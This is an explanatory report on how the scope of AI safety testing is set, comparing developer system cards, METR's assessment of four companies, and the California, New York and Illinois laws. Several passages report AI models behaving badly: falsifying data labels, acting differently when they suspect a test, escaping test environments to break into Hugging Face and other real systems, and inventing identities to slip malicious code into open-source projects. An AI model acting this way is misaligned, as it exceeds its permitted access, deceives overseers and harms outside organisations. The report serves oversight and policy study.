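# Developer-Scoped Safety Testing and Mandatory External Evaluation of AI Systems

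## Who runs a safety test, who sets its scope and who judges the result

A safety test of an artificial intelligence (AI) system checks what harm the system could do and how well its safeguards hold. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes the usual method, in which a tester gives the system a series of questions or staged situations and analyses its responses. Some tests measure ability, such as whether the system could help someone hack a company or build a biological weapon. Others check for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for, and some examine the developer's safety procedures.

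Most of the concern is about frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies test their own models and report results in a "system card", a document they publish with the model. They also invite outsiders to test, but the company mostly decides which dangers anybody tests for, how deeply, and what the outsiders may examine. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that outside evaluators nearly always work under confidential contracts, negotiated case by case, whose terms the public and regulators rarely see.

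In older hazardous industries, such as aviation, nuclear power and mining, regulators set at least part of what an inspector must examine, and the operator cannot remove those items. It is an open question how much of an AI model's risk outsiders should examine in this way.

### Three roles

People often argue about whether an AI test is "independent", which can refer to who runs the test, who chooses what it covers, or who judges whether the result is good enough. One organization can do all three jobs, or several can divide them.

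Drug regulation shows most clearly how these roles can be divided. In the United States, a drug company runs the clinical trials of its own product, while the Food and Drug Administration decides what the trials must show and judges the data. The agency gained these powers after disasters. Brundage and colleagues recount that approval before sale became compulsory only after the sulfanilamide poisonings of 1937 killed more than 100 people, and that the thalidomide tragedy of 1957–1961 led to further requirements on whether a drug works. It matters less than one might expect that the company runs the trial, because the company cannot decide for itself that evidence about headaches is enough for a heart drug.

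In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside research groups (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) would investigate its internal models and safeguards, but it kept a large say over what they examine. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview, and Transluce may use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution about the article's tone, but OpenAI itself acknowledged in a footnote that METR's study would be narrower than the one METR had proposed.

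Anthropic analyzed whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might commit sabotage, and METR then reviewed the method and the evidence. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then addressed. Because these arrangements differ, a person who hears only that "outsiders tested the model" does not know who picked the tests or who decided that the model had passed.

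### What scope and coverage mean

The *scope* of an evaluation is the list of risks, systems, sites and records that the evaluators may or must examine. *Coverage* is the share of a system's listed risk that they do examine, and it depends heavily on how it is measured. Suppose the developer of a hypothetical model lists ten risks and outside evaluators test for four of them. Coverage by item is 40 per cent. If those four risks together carry a tenth of the total expected harm, coverage by weight is 10 per cent. Suppose also that the evaluators spent two days on each risk when a thorough job needed ten. If days can stand in for depth, they did a fifth of the necessary work on a tenth of the risk, and coverage is 2 per cent. All three measures leave out any risk that the developer did not list.

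A *developer risk assessment* is the developer's judgement of how dangerous its system is, together with the tests that support it. An *external evaluation* is testing or review of the system, or of the evidence about it, by people the developer does not employ. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes first-party evaluation by the developer, second-party evaluation by its contractors, and third-party evaluation by people with no commercial or contractual tie to the developer. *Self-scoped testing* is testing whose scope the developer sets, whoever does the work. It includes external evaluation by contractors if the developer writes their brief. *Mandatory coverage* is the part of the scope that a law or regulator fixes and the developer cannot remove.

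A developer can narrow the scope of a safety test by limiting the time available for it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological dangers, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its release. Under the evaluators' own voluntary standard, independent work often needs 20 days or more. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment and, NPR reports, ended up with four days.

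Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or a company, from verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. An outsider who only verifies can check only the claims the developer chose to make. If the developer never claimed that Heron is safe in some respect, the outsider has no claim about it to check.

### The case for letting the developer choose

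The developer knows its system best. Its engineers selected the training data, watched the model change during training and can read internal records that outsiders seldom receive. This experience gives them a better idea than an outside evaluator of where to look for problems. Under their principle of "trust but verify", Bommasani and colleagues give weight to developers' distinctive expertise but ask that others be able to check developers' claims.

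Developers can also test far more often than outside evaluators. A team can run a set of tests on each new version, fix the problems it finds and repeat the tests the next day. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. They have a fraction of the computing budget, staff and specialized tools of the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, with perhaps 15 to 20 at Apollo Research and 21 to 50 at METR. Outside evaluators could not meet the demand if every frontier developer asked for the deepest kind of audit at once, although they could probably provide lighter audits for all of them.

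Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators working inside their offices could carry proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, and the parties have discussed having company employees observe the evaluators. OpenAI says the developer and assessor should agree on scope and access before testing starts. Developers also withhold details of how a model might assist with chemical or biological weapons, since a full account of the danger could serve as instructions.

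Industry groups have also objected that external evaluation is expensive and lacks standards. *Required Evaluations* (2024), from the NTIA, a US government agency that collected public comments on AI accountability, records both complaints. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre said an audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted government to let industry assess itself. The cost argument is strong for a small firm but very weak for companies pursuing trillion-dollar valuations. The argument about standards has held up better. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

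Outsiders may set the wrong scope for a safety test. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential mechanisms of risk, or protect AI companies more than people. Developers might assign their best staff to satisfying an outdated list of requirements while a danger that legislators hadn't foreseen went unexamined. The risk of a wrong scope is probably the most serious argument on the developers' side, because it would remain even if there were plenty of evaluators and they kept every secret.

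### The case against

A developer benefits from a narrow scope because testing for each additional risk takes staff time, may delay a release and may reveal a problem that the company then has to disclose or fix. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. Many of them work for organizations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest of their own. All of this can happen in good faith, since a team that has persuaded itself that a risk is remote will see no reason to pay for a test of it.

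Using outside evaluators does not remove the incentive, since they depend on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Bommasani and colleagues cite the precedent of the energy industry, where companies had unusual insight into their products' effects on the climate and did not fully share it with policymakers. They conclude that people with a commercial interest in a technology should not have sole control over evaluating its risks.

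Outsiders also cannot see what the developer left out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out the reasoning behind a typical test of an existing model:

1. The evaluators list the ways in which the system could cause harm.
2. They design simpler "proxy" tasks that stand in for each kind of harm.
3. They try to get the model to perform those tasks.
4. If it succeeds, they trigger a response, such as holding back the release.

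If the model fails at the tasks, the evaluators infer that it is probably safe. That inference is only as reliable as the list of dangers on which the tasks are based. If a danger is missing from the list, no task tests for it and the results won't reveal it. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators, with help from experts, might be able to cover the ways in which people could misuse a model. They doubt that anyone can currently justify claiming that the list is complete for a model acting on its own, which might find routes to harm that humans overlook. They propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests, with a justification for each, and that outside experts review them.

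Outsiders can also leave things off a list, but they are likely to leave off different things than developers do. Bommasani and colleagues count outsiders' varied backgrounds among the main strengths of third-party work. They also write of thousands of people willing to take part. That figure includes anyone prepared to probe a model, while the workforce of a few hundred includes only people who do the work full time at specialist organizations.

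The public may also mistake a partial test for a full one, and Bommasani and colleagues caution that tests before release can pass for assurances of safety. Financial auditors have long faced this "expectations gap", in which people believe that an audit rules out fraud when the auditor's task is more modest. Heron's developer could truthfully announce that "outside experts tested Heron for dangerous capabilities" even though the tests had only 2 per cent coverage.

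The two cases conflict less than they appear to once the roles are separated. The developer's superior knowledge and computing power, and the shortage of evaluators, are good reasons for it to run most of the tests, but much weaker reasons for it to decide alone what the tests should cover. Secrecy affects who may see the material and what they may publish. The fear of a bad official list is relevant to scope, but it mainly supports letting the developer add items to the list and gives little support to letting it remove them.

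### Why frontier models are hard to inspect

Unlike a heart drug, whose purpose a regulator can specify, a frontier model may be used for tasks as different as writing software and answering medical questions. The harm it can do also depends on the tools it can operate, the filters on its output and the instructions it receives. A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still contribute to harm as part of a larger program that chains many actions together. Reuel told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several systems acting together, adds so many sources of variation that "it's a mess". Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and behave differently.

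The system being inspected also keeps changing. A developer has many versions of a model at once, including snapshots from training, research models, variants for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An inspector might correctly find the best-known version well controlled and miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company. Even when the model stays the same, a new tool or a looser filter can change what it does. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they report that when their computers are overloaded, providers sometimes substitute a weaker version without telling the evaluators.

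Harm can also come from inside the company before a model is released. Staff use unreleased models, and thieves may steal a model before the developer has added safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported the following month that the agents were being tested on their hacking ability at the time. The outside investigators had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Inspections that start at launch come too late for an event like this. Bommasani and colleagues note that biosecurity rules already govern research inside the laboratory, even if nothing leaves it.

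Anyone who wants a scope that the developer cannot narrow has to start from existing practice and law, and then list the risks against which to measure coverage. They must then decide which findings the developer may make itself and how far to accept its own risk assessment. Finally, they must decide how much to inspect, when, and with what notice; who evaluates and who pays; what the evaluators may see and publish; and what happens when the developer objects.

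## What developers and outside evaluators test now

A frontier developer usually decides what to test by following its "safety framework", the published rules on which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's framework tracks three capabilities: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning research that produces better AI. Anthropic's covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and misalignment, the risk that a model pursues something its developer and users did not intend. In September 2026, the two companies published system cards for new models less than three weeks apart.

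### Two system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Astra's outside testers included the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the nonprofit SecureBio, Apollo Research, and the security companies Irregular and Gray Swan. The table's entries for Opus 5.5 come from the card's executive summary, so outsiders may have tested for a risk even if that column names no outsider for it.

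| Risk | OpenAI's own tests of Astra | Outside tests of Astra, with time and access | Anthropic's summary for Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Four tests of laboratory know-how, four of biological design, and two that OpenAI is retiring | SecureBio; card gives no duration; unreleased versions, one without biological refusals | Could help make known weapons, but not novel ones |
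| Cyberattacks | Four public and two internal sets of tasks; staff-supervised attacks on a browser and an operating system | Irregular; card gives no duration; three sets of tasks in closed environments | Matches or exceeds two earlier Claude models on all internal tests reported |
| AI self-improvement | Five tests | None reported | Far from replacing Anthropic's researchers; external testing agreed |
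| Misalignment and evasion of monitoring | Tests of deception and rule-breaking; a replay of about 54,000 internal tasks | AISI, in "a limited amount of testing time"; Apollo, three days | Risk of catastrophic harm is low |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals) and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in what it reads) | Automated attacks on a very large scale | Four unnamed firms, with partial views of the safeguards; Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks; card gives no durations | No evidence of a critical jailbreak; prompt injection results similar to or better than Opus 5's |
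| Everyday harms, such as self-harm and harm to minors | Tests for each | None reported | Broadly comparable to Opus 5 |

OpenAI states the testing time of only one outside group, Apollo, which had three days. For two of those days, Apollo had fast access to a version of Astra with a visible "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. NPR reported that SecureBio had four days, a figure that is not in the card. OpenAI also does not explain who chose the risks that each outside group tested, or whether any group asked to test something else. It does report that AISI could not complete its tests of whether Astra can evade monitoring during long tasks.

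In a simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Astra's written reasoning referred to the possibility of a test in 41 per cent of samples at one high setting and 51 per cent at the highest. Because of this and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

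Self-improvement is the clearest gap in the outside testing of Astra. OpenAI decided that the model had not reached the "High" threshold in this category, and the card reports no outside assessment. Outsiders covered the other two capabilities in OpenAI's framework. Some of the self-improvement tests would have been hard to give to outsiders, such as one that uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's internal experiments. Others need only a small language model and a rented processor, so an outside group could have run them. Anthropic did arrange outside testing of the same risk for Opus 5.5. Its summary does not name the tester, but it was very probably METR, which published the results of its own pre-release evaluation of the model on the same day.

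OpenAI and AISI also got different results when they tested whether Astra would attack systems outside its task. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking problems and planted a decoy system nearby that the model had no permission to attack. Astra never attacked it. AISI ran a simulated hacking exercise that appeared to have left internet access open by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. For example, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to get the code accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it went after outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. AISI warned that Astra often suspected a simulation, which may have influenced its behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged that its decoy test covered only two planted services. Even so, OpenAI's test alone would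 have given a much better impression of the model.

OpenAI's own tests found more hacking ability in Astra than those of Irregular, an outside evaluator. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in Irregular's tests, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In OpenAI's test, Astra attacked a browser with the help of up to 64 subordinate agents. It broke into a version that lacked some protections after 29 hours, and into the official release after another 12. Irregular and OpenAI may define "hardened" slightly differently. Still, OpenAI probably relied more on its own tests than on Irregular's when it placed Astra in its highest cyber category, "Critical".

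The four outside firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that drew out help with writing attacks, and the company then added countermeasures. One measured part of that search used about 200,000 processor-hours, and the attacking programs could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. The outside firms could see only which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, so their finding fewer jailbreaks mostly reflects the access OpenAI gave them rather than their skill.

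### Changes from one release to the next

Outside testing varies from model to model, even within one company. The contents list of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, includes tests of biological and cyber capabilities by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and cyber tests by AISI and Irregular. The corresponding chapters on Astra, a more capable model and the first of the two to reach the highest cyber category, list only SecureBio and Irregular as outside testers. Those chapters report no government testing of capabilities, though government testers may have examined Astra's hacking ability without OpenAI reporting it in the card.

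Testing before release can also miss the version that customers get. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch, but AISI was unable to test the final configuration properly. OpenAI said its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. Outsiders did take part in those campaigns, but OpenAI organized them and reported the results, so Transformer slightly overstates the problem when it concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model is safe.

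Anthropic's arrangements also changed over the summer. In July, the company reported in its card for Claude Opus 5 that AISI had tested the model on a "cyber range", a practice network for simulated attacks. Anthropic later withheld its newest model from the institute before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. By then, it had paused some external cyber evaluations after a model misbehaved during one of AISI's tests. Caution may have been a good reason to stop, but the decision was the developer's, and it left a government institute unable to test a frontier model before release.

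Each developer has different gaps in its outside testing. OpenAI reported no outside check of Astra's ability to improve AI, but had AISI examine the model's alignment before release. Anthropic obtained an outside check of that ability for Opus 5.5 and the models before it, but withheld a model from AISI. These differences seem more likely to come from each company's relationships, schedule and recent troubles than from differences in the underlying dangers.

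### METR's assessment of four companies

System cards cover one model at a time, usually around its launch. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, covers companies instead. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the AI agents they use internally. This is the broadest outside assessment so far in the number of companies and the range of internal evidence.

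Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. It also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR ran its own tests on these models and on public ones. It also drew on system cards, other published work, and the findings of one of its staff, who had spent three weeks red-teaming (staging trial attacks on) part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. It then wrote a private report for each company and a public one about all four.

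METR examined in unusual depth whether four companies' agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence by means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It did not set out to assess other risks, such as whether a customer could use a model to make a weapon or attack a power grid, or whether a chatbot harms its users.

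METR also published the terms, which is rare. The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval. But they kept a good deal of control in other ways:

- A company could leave silently, for any reason, at any point before it approved the use of its private information.
- A company could redact or anonymize any private information about itself. METR noted a redaction explicitly only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
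- METR sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date, as a notice and not a request for approval, and made minor edits in response to comments.

The report names four participants, but because companies could leave silently, outsiders can't tell whether a fifth joined and dropped out because it disliked what METR was finding. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the terms and some smaller decisions. For example, it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions and thinks future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure.

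METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026, and its website lists a second exercise for August to October. On the same page, METR now recommends that such assessments examine a developer's internal incidents, whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment, whether internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is accelerating the company's own progress. The pace of progress is a separate subject in the new proposal, whereas in the pilot METR asked about it as one input to its judgment of rogue deployments. This subject is close to the capability that no outsider is reported to have tested in Astra.

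A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also spent three weeks stress-testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. METR reported in October that they had found a number of new vulnerabilities. The two had several times longer than Apollo or SecureBio had with Astra, and they were not working to a product launch deadline. METR has separately reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports.

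### How often outsiders test each risk

A handful of cards and one large assessment cannot establish what is typical. That would require a count, across many models, of how often outsiders test each kind of danger, and the available evidence is patchy. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using STREAM, a framework for what such reports should disclose. It covers only one area of risk, and the reports it chose were among the most detailed. It examines how well developers describe their chemical and biological tests, so it is little help in determining how much of the testing outsiders do.

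METR's list of model evaluations contains 15 reports from March 2023 to September 2026, all on what models can do autonomously. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It produced the other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without any company's involvement. The list does not include Google, Meta, xAI or Astra, although Google and Meta joined the assessment of internal agents.

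Nine of the 15 reports date from 2025 and only two from 2026, but METR's 2026 work also includes the four-company assessment, the two monitoring exercises and the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The most experienced evaluators have moved part of their effort from testing models to assessing companies. The list covers only one organization and leaves out biological and cyber testing. A proper count would also need to record how long each test lasted and what access the evaluator had. Otherwise, Apollo's three days with Astra would count the same as three weeks inside OpenAI.

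### When models under test reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several models broke into or attacked real computer systems during testing. These incidents are the best available evidence of what existing testing scopes left out.

The first to become public was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which had escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

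OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own transcripts. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July, reports three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from an outside party's test environment, or while interacting with one, and then gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Anthropic deserves credit for looking and for publishing what it found, but it already had the transcripts and began the review only after another company's accident.

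eWeek reports that in another incident, during AISI testing, researchers counted 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project, using fake identities to win the maintainer's approval. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the provider's cyber safeguards, so the runs did not resemble commercial use. Anthropic said that both failures in security controls and the model's behaviour contributed to the incident.

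In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added cases that the company itself had observed. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and says they had minimal real-world impact. Some came from ordinary internal use, which a test of a finished product would not cover.

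Existing tests mainly measured how capable a model was and whether the released version would refuse dangerous requests. They focused much less on whether a model might attack someone during the test itself. OpenAI wrote its decoy test only after the Hugging Face attack. When it ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, without the usual cyber safeguards, the model mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4 per cent of cases at its highest setting. OpenAI had deliberately chosen the hardest problems, so the figure does not show how the model behaves in everyday use. Even a fairly insensitive test could have detected behaviour this frequent, but only if someone had thought to test for it beforehand, a weakness that Barnett and Thiergart identified in 2024.

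METR came closest to anticipating the attack. Its assessment of the four companies treated misbehaviour by internal agents as a serious possibility, and the assessment period ended almost four months beforehand. Other outside evaluators generally did less well. For example, AISI's test of attacks on open-source projects, which caught Astra, was based on cases that had already occurred.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the recently disclosed incidents had made the company less certain.

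More outside testing would not necessarily have prevented the accidents. Anthropic's three intrusions involved test environments that belonged to outside parties, and AISI's runs show that a government evaluator can expose the public to a model just as a company can. An evaluator who takes a dangerous model, turns off its safeguards and connects it to the internet is also operating a hazardous system. A scope that covers the developer's laboratory but not the evaluator's would miss some of the places where these accidents happened.

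## What the law requires outsiders to check

The European Union regulates general-purpose models through its AI Act. In the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, the rules for frontier developers come mostly from the states. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. All three laws require developers to publish how they manage those risks, but only the Illinois law requires an outsider to check. That requirement begins in 2028, and the outsider will mainly check whether the developer followed its own rules.

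### Which developers and dangers the laws cover

The three laws use nearly the same definitions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including later rounds of training. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California's SB 53 uses both thresholds. New York adopted California's revenue threshold when it amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A start-up with a very capable model and little revenue would be exempt from most of the duties.

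Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
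- evade the control of its developer or user.

California uses the same definition, and New York's amended act is very close to it. (Some summaries still give New York's threshold as 100 people, which appears to come from the act before its amendment.)

This definition is in effect a short official list of dangers, and it omits much of what developers already test, including everyday harms and AI self-improvement. An assessor could perhaps treat self-improvement as a route to loss of control, but the definition has no wording to that effect.

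The threshold for harm also excludes most accidents that have happened so far. OpenAI's agents carried out something very like an unsupervised cyberattack when they broke into Hugging Face, but the laws cover attacks that could injure dozens of people or cost a billion dollars. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that SB 53 sets a high bar for the incidents companies must report. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked California agencies how to extend reporting to "loss-of-control incidents" such as the summer's hackings.

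### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

SB 53 became law in 2025, a year after Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "very light-touch" in an analysis written shortly before it passed, *SB 53* (2025). A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including how it secures unreleased models, manages the risks of using its models internally, and defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law does not set those thresholds. According to the committee, developers simply have to set out "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks.

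Under SB 53, a developer's framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and the report that accompanies each new model must summarize how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum for that involvement, so a developer that gave evaluators three days and another that gave them three months could both comply by disclosing it.

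An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped this requirement, along with several others, to meet opponents' objections. A later analysis by the same committee, *SB 813* (2026), explains that auditors would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols. Losing the audits mattered less for scope than it sounds, because developers would still have decided what auditors could hold them to.

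There is a serious argument for leaving this much to developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while late ones leave the public exposed. According to the paper, SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management but makes them disclose evidence that can inform later laws. The paper adds that SB 53 should not be the last word and that California needs to strengthen its system of outside evaluation.

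New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much the same pattern. Earlier drafts included a third-party audit requirement, but the final act does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Josephine Schwab, a researcher on AI governance, criticizes this result in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*. Developers must describe how they use third parties, but the act does not specify who is qualified to assess a model, what form the assessment should take, or whether regulators should see the results. A developer could therefore comply by hiring either rigorous evaluators or consultants who do only a superficial review.

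Schwab also sees a perverse incentive in New York's law, which makes it a violation for a developer to break its own framework. The legally safest framework is therefore one that promises very little. California and Illinois also bind developers to what they write, so their laws create the same incentive. Developers may not act on it, because frameworks are public and a company that cut its promises would have to explain itself to customers, journalists and its own staff.

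### What an Illinois auditor will check

Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The developer chooses the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other.

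The act requires an audit only of compliance with "this Section", meaning section 10, which contains the duties to write and follow a framework, publish a report with each new model, and send the state a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use. The audit does not have to cover the duty to report safety incidents, which is in section 15. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as a check on the developer's obligations under the whole act.

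Under section 10, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied and describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for this work, including unredacted versions of anything it has published.

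Suppose the developer of Heron, a hypothetical frontier model, has a framework that sets a threshold for help with biological weapons and promises a four-day outside test before each release. An Illinois auditor could establish whether the test took place, whether the outsiders had the full four days, and whether managers applied the threshold. But the act gives the auditor no standard for judging whether four days is too short or the threshold too high. The auditor's recommendations concern how the developer can better ensure compliance, even if what it promised is weak.

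The developer can also change its promise. If it cuts the outside test to two days, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The next auditor would then check whether the outside testers were given two days.

The Illinois act does limit this freedom in two ways. The framework must address catastrophic risk as the act defines it, so an auditor might reasonably object to one that ignored an entire branch of the definition, such as models that evade control. Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Since the audit covers the whole section, an auditor may have to consider whether Heron's developer had grounds for calling a risk low. This could bring the auditor much closer to assessing the risk itself, but the act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith and doesn't require the auditor to test the model. How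 far auditors go will depend a lot on how ambitious the first ones are.

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported SB 315. They may sincerely want oversight, but their support could also be explained by the fact that the law lets developers set the standards they are measured against.

### Auditing a framework and testing against an outside list

A compliance audit and an evaluation against an official list can involve the same people, documents and models, but they may cover different dangers. A compliance audit usually omits any danger that is missing from the developer's framework. If the state writes the list, the evaluator has to examine every danger on it, even those the developer considers remote.

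Schwab divides the work of an outside assessor into four jobs:

1. Check that the developer does what its framework describes.
2. Repeat the developer's tests of the model's capabilities, to see whether its results are accurate or selective.
3. Attack the safeguards, to see whether they hold.
4. Judge whether the framework is fit to manage the risks it addresses.

Illinois clearly requires only the first. Schwab considers the fourth arguably the most important and also the hardest, because no authoritative standard exists for a good framework. She wants the legislature to require it anyway and let regulators write the minimum criteria later. Until then, assessors would have to rely on their own judgement. That seems tolerable if they only publish an opinion, but would be harder to defend if an unfavourable opinion led to a fine.

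A federal proposal went further than Illinois. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, each large frontier developer would have to retain a federally licensed verifier twice a year. The verifier would check the developer's compliance with the act and assess whether its framework, risk monitoring and risk mitigation were adequate. Under this draft, the developer would still write the first version of the scope, but Heron's verifier could say that a four-day test was too short.

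Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made the clearest call for a fixed list of dangers in June 2026. He argued that models above a threshold of computing power should undergo mandatory testing by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Of these, the state laws leave out only automated AI research. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would give evaluators access to the company's most capable models and its unredacted risk report. The evaluators would then publish a review explaining where they disagree with the developer's main claims and giving their own assessment of each listed risk.

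Anthropic already tests for all four dangers, so the list would be less of a burden on it than on a competitor that doesn't. The list also wouldn't address everyday harms. Still, it would have required an outside test of Astra's ability to improve AI.

Opponents in California have warned that an official list could be a bad one. When the state considered creating a seven-member commission to set AI safety standards, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI. It preferred established standards organizations, which bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also warns that there is little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise.

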